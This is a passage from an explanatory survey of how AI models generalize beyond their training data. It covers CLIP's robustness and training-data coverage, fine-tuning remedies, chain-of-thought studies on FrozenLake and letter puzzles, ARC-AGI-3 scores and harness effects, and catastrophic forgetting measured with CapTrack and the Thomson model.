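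This removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on everything. A standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP's margin over that expected score, its effective robustness on sketches, therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so the lookalikes accounted for only about a seventh of it.

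ObjectNet shows familiar objects from odd angles. Only 266,000 pictures in LAION were more similar to ObjectNet's pictures than ImageNet's were. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted them from the training data, CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet hardly changed, going from 44.0% to 43.7%. CLIP's success on this test therefore can't come mainly from training pictures that resemble the test pictures, at least by this measure of similarity.

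The experiment did not remove all sketches from the training data. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could have learned what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs, then combined the two. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and said that removing a whole style would require a classifier able to recognise it.

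### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by texture, since photographs keep fine texture while sketches, paintings and graphics simplify it. They trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the pictures classified with confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in a collection pruned for the 2023 study were renditions.

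They then trained CLIP on different collections of 57 million pictures and cleaned the test sets too, since several contained pictures of the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training pictures | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
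| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on random web pictures, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The comparison is strong because the training sets were the same size and the two models did about equally well on photographs. The proportion of accuracy lost on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that it would be similar for larger ones too.

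The abstract's claim that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too sweeping. A score of 17.8% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. On natural shifts such as ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as those trained on the full mixture, so its robustness there did not depend on training on sketches or paintings.

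The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP needs many training pictures in a style similar to the test sketches, but not close matches to them. It probably applies what it learns about a style from one object to another, which is generalization, though more modest than handling a style it has never seen. Neither experiment tested this directly, which would require deleting every sketch of dogs from the training data while keeping the sketches of cats.

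In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported a case where CLIP did poorly on images unlike its training data. CLIP read digitally rendered text well but scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, lower than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. They found almost no similar images in the training data and concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization".

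### How often must a concept appear?

Coverage is also a matter of degree, since a collection may contain ten pictures of a rare bird and a million of dogs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it, because captions often leave out what is shown or mention things that aren't there. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

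Each tenfold increase in the number of examples raised performance by about the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird raises accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points take 9,000 more pictures, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more. Most concepts in all five collections were rare, and the same ones tended to be rare in each, so adding another web collection does little to even out coverage.

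Training pictures of common concepts might also be more likely to resemble test pictures, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION pictures most similar to the test pictures and trained again. Overall performance fell sharply, but frequency still predicted which concepts the model handled well. They saw the same trend with a collection of generated pictures and captions. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons, such as fine differences between bird species, so the slope doesn't measure only the effect of adding examples. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that CLIP recognises rare concepts as well as common ones.

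### A 2026 comparison on video

The multimodal benchmark by Dong and colleagues, from the previous section, lets us compare foundation models with smaller models trained for a task. One of its datasets, HAC, shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions, such as sleeping and swimming. Another, EPIC-Kitchens, has eight classes of action filmed in three kitchens by people wearing cameras. The smaller models were trained on video and sound from two of the three groups or kitchens and tested on the third.

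Dong and colleagues ran the same tests on CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 open model that handles images and text, without training either model on the task. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last row shows ordinary models trained on data from the test group or kitchen itself, as an estimate of the achievable accuracy.

| Model | HAC | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version tested | 91.08 | 32.95 |
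| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 87.03 | 35.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 74.66 | 39.71 |
| Ordinary training on the other groups or kitchens | 68.93 | 59.78 |
| Best specialised method for each dataset | 70.95 | 64.87 |
| Training on the test group or kitchen | 92.81 | 71.05 |

CLIP nearly matched the models trained on the test groups of HAC, where the main change is in visual style. With cartoons as the test group, it scored 83.9%, while ordinary training on humans and animals scored 53.4%. The LAION experiments would lead us to expect this, since the web is full of cartoons. But in the kitchens, the best foundation model was about 20 points behind ordinary training and 25 behind the best specialised method. Close-up footage of kitchen work is probably much rarer in web data, and the actions are harder to tell apart, but the benchmark does not separate these two explanations for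 the gap.

The smaller models in the kitchen test had learned the task in two other kitchens, while the foundation models were given only the names of the actions. The result is therefore not evidence that foundation models are worse starting points. Fine-tuning the foundation models on those two kitchens would be the fairer comparison, but Dong and colleagues did not do this. They also tested only two families of models, both old by the standards of late 2026.

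The benchmark results are further evidence that coverage matters. With ordinary training, adding a second source kitchen raised accuracy from 51.25% to 59.78%, a gain of 8.5 points. Replacing ordinary training with the best specialised method added 5.1 points. For motor faults, training on three operating conditions instead of one added 27 points, more than three times the gain from the best specialised method. Some of these gains may come from having more examples, since extra sources usually add examples as well as variety.

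Having sound as a second input did little to protect the models when video was missing. On HAC, removing the sound lowered the trained models' accuracy by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9. A stronger audio network did not close the gap, which suggests the sound carried less usable information about these actions. Hiding one input at random during training helped slightly, raising sound-only accuracy from 28.5% to 32.7% with almost no loss when both inputs were present.

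### Why fine-tuning can reduce robustness

A developer who wants better results in kitchens would normally fine-tune the model on kitchen videos, but this can reduce the robustness that made the foundation model attractive. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained only a new classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, and it also rose on ImageNetV2. But it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Radford and colleagues said they could not confidently explain the result, but the new classifier may have learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet.

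Fine-tuning the whole network adds another risk, which Kumar and colleagues called feature distortion in 2022. Pretraining produces features that work for many kinds of input. Fine-tuning changes these features for inputs like those in the new training data but leaves them mostly unchanged for other inputs. The final layer, which turns features into answers, adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

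A model with three weights is enough to show this. Its output is v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so only the final weight v needs to change, from 0 to 1. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ happens to be 0.

- If the developer trains only v, it rises to 1 and the model is right for every input.
- If the developer trains all three weights in small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1. They stop at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model now gets every training example right, but b₂ has received no correction and is still 1. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 0.79 instead of 1.

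The ordinary test would not reveal the error if x₂ is also 0 in the test data. Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to train the final layer first, then the whole network. In this example, v would already be 1 when the second stage began, so training would not move b₁ from its correct value.

Averaging weights is another remedy, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed for models like CLIP in 2022. The developer keeps a copy of the original weights, fine-tunes the model, and then mixes the two versions:

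θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

α is the fine-tuned model's share in the weighted average, so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For a linear classifier, averaging the weights also averages the scores. Suppose a positive score means "dog". The original model gives a sketch of a dog +2 and an unusual photograph of a dog −1, while the fine-tuned model gives them −1 and +3. Each model gets one picture wrong, but with α = 0.5 the scores are +0.5 and +1, so both pictures are classified correctly. Averaging can't help with a picture that both models get badly wrong.

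Large networks are not linear, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces one that performs far worse than either. Averaging tends to work after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model started from the original and its weights have not moved far. The mixed model can then keep much of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning and regain some of the robustness lost, and it needs no extra compute when it runs. The developer still has to choose α, usually without examples of the shifts that will occur in use.

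Fine-tuning may not remove all of the robustness advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet and found that their robustness fell but remained significant. This loss has to be measured on shifted data, because accuracy on the new task can rise while robustness falls.

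## Can reasoning models solve kinds of problems they were not trained on?

CLIP answers in one step, so it depends heavily on having seen something similar before. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps could help it solve unfamiliar problems, just as someone who has learned long division can divide numbers they have never seen. But a model might also learn to write steps that work only for problems like those in its training data. Researchers can most easily tell which of these a model has learned when they control that data.

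### Finding a path across a frozen lake

In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) used FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the model has to list the moves that get a player across a square grid to a treasure while avoiding holes. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 maps of 3×3 to 6×6 squares and tested it on maps of up to 10×10.

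The treasure can be close to the player even on a large map, so Neuhaus and colleagues made a second set of large maps on which the treasure and the player were at least six rows or six columns apart. On a 6×6 map, they can be at most five rows or columns apart, so these maps were outside the training range in both size and distance.

The experiments also varied the form of the map and the written reasoning. The model received the map as a picture or as text, such as a list of coordinates for the player, treasure and holes. Its reasoning could describe each move in words, restate the coordinates after each move, or both. In another version, the model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares already explored. The table gives average accuracy.

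| Map format | Written reasoning | Sizes seen in training | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Picture | Words | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Words | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and words | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |

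When the treasure was far away, reasoning in words made little difference to accuracy, but restating the coordinates raised it from 7% to 75%. The maps and the starting model were the same, so the improvement came from the format of the reasoning. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that restating the map helps the model keep track of the player's position. Training on every shortest route for the same 1,000 maps, instead of one route per map, raised the best score on distant treasures from 83% to 91%.

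Accuracy on maps of familiar size predicted these differences poorly. LatentUM, another model, solved 99% of those maps but only 4% of the large maps with a distant treasure.

Detours were harder for all the models. Random maps have few holes, so the shortest route rarely has to double back. On larger maps, the A* model solved 48% of those whose shortest route needed three of the four directions, 17% of those that needed all four, and 1% of those that needed eight turns. Even on maps of familiar size, it solved only 52% of those that needed all four directions. The A* algorithm finds a route on all of these maps, so the model had not learned to carry it out reliably. Fine-tuning on 1,000 more maps that needed four directions raised the model's success rate on such maps from 52% to 96% at familiar sizes and from 17% to 55% at larger sizes.

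### Letter puzzles and small models

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found a much sharper breakdown. They trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The puzzles used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

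The models solved 100% of puzzles with combinations they were trained on. In one test, the training data included the alphabet operation applied twice and the two operations in either order, but never the move-to-the-end operation applied twice. The models solved only 0.01% of puzzles with that missing combination. They always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the final answer wrong, apparently because they completed the puzzle as if it used one of the combinations they were trained on.

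Conversely, models that had practised the operations in one order got every answer right in the reverse order, because the order doesn't affect the result, but their intermediate strings were all wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning is correct.

Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models that failed on a new combination, however, learned it quickly once about 1.5 in 10,000 examples in further training showed it.

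### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments support this for models with very narrow training. The training data had only two operations in three combinations, so little in it favoured learning each operation separately over memorising the combinations. The same problem arose with the pictures of stars and moons, where position predicted the label as well as shape did. A frontier model is trained on a great many operations in many different orders, so its training data more strongly favours learning them separately.

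Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their puzzles and saw similar declines. But narrow fine-tuning can itself make a model less robust, as it did with CLIP. In tests by Neuhaus and colleagues, the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, a newer model, solved 78% of the large FrozenLake maps with distant treasures before any fine-tuning and 50% after fine-tuning with coordinates and words. The 4-billion-weight version improved from 26% to 87%, so fine-tuning does not always make a model less robust.

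Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss and TV measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 to 1, then

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · TV + an allowance for sampling error

When the test problems never occur in training, TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the loss can be. The theorem is therefore consistent with a model failing on entirely new problems, but does not imply that it will.

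Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can repeat these experiments on them, because the training data is secret. Researchers can instead test the models on new problems that they invent and keep private.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, test how well people and machines learn new tasks from little experience. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. For each task in ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public found the solution, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best in 2026 scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

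The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, select a cell, or undo a move. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine several rules. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from the web should give little direct help. The foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. It designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and to use mostly different rules.

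The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes all of them in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the rest scores 40%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

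The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level comes only from the people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

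### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, and finishing a level just before that limit earns about 4%. A score below 1% therefore means the models failed most levels outright. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

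The table shows scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
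| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. Those scores come from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for less than two months.

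ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the setup changes the score so much

OpenAI examined the standard setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. After every action, the software kept the model's moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth as many output tokens. The weights were the same, so the original setup had kept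 the model from doing as well as it could.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort.

The adapter gives the model no information about the games, and human testers also remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapter score seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, which is the reason ARC Prize gave for it, according to The Decoder. It also measures a useful skill, since a model working on a long task may have to decide for itself what to write down.

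Astra's notes resemble the reasoning that worked best in FrozenLake. The notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code, for example "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In both cases, the models did much better when they had an explicit record of the current state.

Results are harder to interpret when people build a harness specially for the benchmark. Researchers designed some harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on others. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99%, but on the public games, which anyone could study in advance.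 The foundation does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, because software that just replays human moves scores 100% on those games.

### Has training made the games familiar?

Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still train it on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier benchmarks. A model can invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, few private puzzles would differ much from the training data. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

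The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not establish whether OpenAI trained it on the public games or on imitations of them. The timing is consistent with such training but also with general improvement, since the same models got better at mathematics and programming over those months.

Claude Opus 4.6's result on one game is some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. The model reached 97.1% on that game with a special harness, and it could hardly have trained on the game because it was already available when the games came out. It had enough general ability to play at least that game, although the people who built the harness supplied part of the strategy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the competition's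 public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short sequences of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. This is learning from experience within one game, whereas Continual Learning Bench tests whether such learning carries over to later tasks.

Although the games in this benchmark are new to the models, the format is now familiar. A format that no developer has had time to prepare for would be a stronger test. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and its first scores will be more informative than those from a year later.

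### Proofs of open problems

Familiarity cannot explain a correct proof of an open problem in the same way, because no training text contains the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

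This proof rules out the idea that models can only repeat or slightly vary known results. But it solved a new problem in a familiar field, so it isn't evidence about new kinds of problems. Models train on a vast amount of mathematics, including the theory of prime numbers, and developers reward them for correct proofs. Alpöge also guided the approach until late in the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have found alone.

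According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team connects this proof to the games because both require setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The team also points to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force. If the same abilities produced results in number theory, fluid equations and unfamiliar games, they are fairly general.

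*ARC-AGI-3* had proposed a narrower view in the spring, that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the proofs are consistent with this view. Astra's success at the games is harder to reconcile with the first condition, because the games need so little specialised knowledge. Training on imitations of the games could have supplied that knowledge, which is another reason it matters what Astra trained on.

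### What a perfect checker contributes

A checker is useful both in training, where developers can use it to reward correct answers, and when the model is in use. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a perfect checker would identify. Without a checker, choosing an attempt at random gives only a 1% chance of getting a correct proof.

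Checking each step also makes long arguments possible. If a model gets 99.99% of steps right, an unchecked argument of 10,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of having no mistakes. With Lean, the model can find and correct each mistake before building on it.

Many tasks have no such checker. Nobody can run a program to tell whether a company should enter a new market, and a robot cannot undo dropping a glass. Results on the games do not show how models would do on these tasks, because a player sees the outcome of every action and knows when it has reached the next level. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The researchers could check every route in FrozenLake, but the models got no feedback before answering.

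A slightly imperfect checker can be much less useful than a perfect one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 100. If the model is right in 1% of its attempts, about half of the answers the checker accepts will be wrong. More attempts will produce more accepted answers, but about half of them will still be wrong.

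## Why does training on something new erase what a model knew?

A developer can prepare a model for unfamiliar problems by training it on examples of them, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with FrozenLake maps. But this training changes weights that the model also uses for tasks it learned earlier, so it can get worse at those tasks.

### Forgetting how to add 1

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989, in experiments that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the corresponding sums that include a 2. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after five more rounds and 0% by the fifteenth.

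People forget more gradually. In an earlier experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". When they then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, their memory of the first pairs faded slowly. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference, an early name for catastrophic forgetting.

### How a training step on one task affects another

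The gradient of a task's loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on task B subtracts B's gradient, g_B, times a small step size η, from the weights. If g_A is the gradient for task A, the step changes A's loss by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, a training step on B also lowers A's loss, but if it is negative, the step makes the model worse at A.

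A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.5. This fits task A, where the input (1, 1) should give 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should also give 1, but the model gives 0.5. Training on B raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, because x₂ is zero and so w₂ has no effect on the answer. The model is now right on B, but its answer on A has risen from 1 to 1.5.

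We can check the formula halfway through, when w₁ is 0.75. If the loss is half the squared error, A's gradient is (0.25, 0.25) and B's is (−0.25, 0), so their dot product is −0.0625. A training step on B with step size 0.1 should then raise A's loss by about 0.0063. The exact increase is 0.0066, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. At the start, the model makes no error on A, so A's gradient is zero and the formula predicts no increase in A's loss from the first step. The gradients conflict only after the weights have begun to move.

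The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (1, 0) give correct answers on both. Training on A and B together would reach these weights, but training on B alone cannot, because none of B's examples lowers w₂.

Shared weights can also help. If both weights had started at 0, training on B alone would have ended at (1, 0) and solved A without any examples of A. Interference in this model depends on how much the inputs overlap. For example, training on the input (1, −1) would not change the output for (1, 1). French argued that interference in larger networks likewise depends on how much their internal representations overlap. He reduced forgetting by making fewer units respond strongly to each input, but these sparse networks tended to generalize less well to new examples.

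### The accuracy table

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on a series of tasks and test it on all of them after each stage. The results form a table in which a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 86% | 35% |
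| After training on task 3 | 75% | 80% | 88% |

With T tasks, the usual measures are:

- *Accuracy just after learning* is the average of the diagonal entries a(j, j), here (90 + 86 + 88)/3 = 88%.
- *Final accuracy* is the average of the last row, a(T, j), here (75 + 80 + 88)/3 = 81%.
- *Forgetting* is the drop a(j, j) − a(T, j), averaged over every task except the last. Here the drops are 15 and 6 points, so average forgetting is 10.5 points. Some researchers measure the drop from the best earlier score instead.

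It follows that

final accuracy = accuracy just after learning − ((T − 1)/T) · forgetting

which gives 88 − (2/3) · 10.5 = 81. Low forgetting is therefore not enough. A model that reaches only 60% on each task and stays there has no forgetting, but its final accuracy is 21 points lower than in the example. Negative forgetting means that later training improved an earlier task, which is backward transfer. The entries above the diagonal can reveal forward transfer, as when training on task 2 raises accuracy on task 3 from 25% to 35%.

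Nobody can fill in such a table for a foundation model, because pretraining teaches a vast number of skills that no one has listed. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues) summarises an October 2025 seminar. The participants noted that testing a model for forgetting can take more resources than fine-tuning it, and that even large sets of benchmarks cover its abilities only sparsely.

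### Forgetting one question at a time

A model's average score can stay the same while the model loses some facts and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore tracked individual questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026). They counted the questions a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it (forgetting), and those that changed from wrong to right (backward transfer).

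Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so some changes come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% both before and after training on questions with four options, with 15% of its answers changing from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, getting 30% wrong implies that it got another 10% right by luck. About 30% of these lucky answers will be wrong the second time, which accounts for 3 of the 15 points. The corrected forgetting is therefore 12%, even though the average score didn't change.

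Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training, on about 100 sets of questions. Forgetting was usually low (below 10%) or moderate (10% to 20%), and less severe than most earlier studies had suggested. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, and the largest gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason gave a similar pattern, with high forgetting (above 20%) on questions about culture. Models trained further on narrow programming data forgot much more than models trained on a broad mixture.

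These categories can make losses sound smaller than they are, because the percentages are out of all the questions. In the example above, the model truly knew only 60% of the answers at first, so a "moderate" loss of 12 points is a fifth of what it knew. In addition, the study covers models released by developers, who may have discarded versions that forgot more.

Research from the 1990s offers one reason why forgetting in large models is usually milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's network. French reports that catastrophic interference disappeared when researchers pretrained a network on random examples from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned, so they disturbed it less. But pretraining doesn't always protect a model. According to Kanan and colleagues, Joost van de Weijer reported at the 2025 seminar that image generators showed catastrophic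 forgetting on three different measures, even after updates that changed the weights very little.

### CapTrack: forgetting beyond facts

A model can keep its factual knowledge and still become worse to work with. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built *CapTrack* to detect such changes, using 28 existing benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. It divides a model's abilities into three groups:

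- CAN covers what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, or working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including how readily it answers and at what length.
- HOW covers how well it carries out instructions, uses tools and keeps track of a conversation.

In one case, Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data. Compared with the original model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 0.4%, but its performance on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only MMLU-Pro would have missed this forgetting.

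One study tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families after training them for legal and medical work. In the legal experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered knowledge and skill scores by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, while Qwen's scores stayed stable. Multilingual performance fell by up to 29.4%, and answers from Llama and Gemma became more than a third shorter. In a controlled comparison of training methods, supervised fine-tuning caused average losses of 12.66%, while training on preferences between pairs of answers caused losses below 3%.

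Training on the same amount of general instruction data did not consistently reduce forgetting, so specialisation was not the main cause. Not every change is a loss. On tasks with missing information, Gemma's rate of attempting an answer fell by 54.9%. CapTrack counts this as forgetting, but refusing may be right when the user hasn't given enough information to answer the question. Some users will also prefer shorter answers.

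### The Thomson models

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used CapTrack while developing *Thomson*, a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that had already been post-trained. They took steps against forgetting at every stage, so the results show how much forgetting remains despite those efforts. The first stage produced Snowdon, a version with altered values, and later stages added professional knowledge and skills. The table gives scores from a separate set of final tests.

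| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 88.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 33.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

Across all the benchmarks, including the professional ones, the average rose from 73.0 to 78.5, while the average for coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The drop on Terminal-Bench equals about five of its 89 tasks, so chance may explain part of it. But the small Thomson model also scored lower than its original, at 40.5 compared with 45.2. In both sizes, the loss had already appeared in Snowdon, before the training on legal and news documents, so those documents did not cause it. Chen, Parker and colleagues call coding the only domain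 with mild forgetting, although the large model's score on a robustness test in the safety group also fell, from 66.7 to 60.3.

They conclude that forgetting in foundation models is usually a slow loss of particular abilities, which is harder to detect than the rarer sudden collapse. They also found that further pretraining did the most damage to abilities the model had acquired in post-training.

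### Is the old knowledge gone?

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge needed for the right one. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned the old material very quickly, which means much of it was still in the weights. Later work found cases where relearning was slower.

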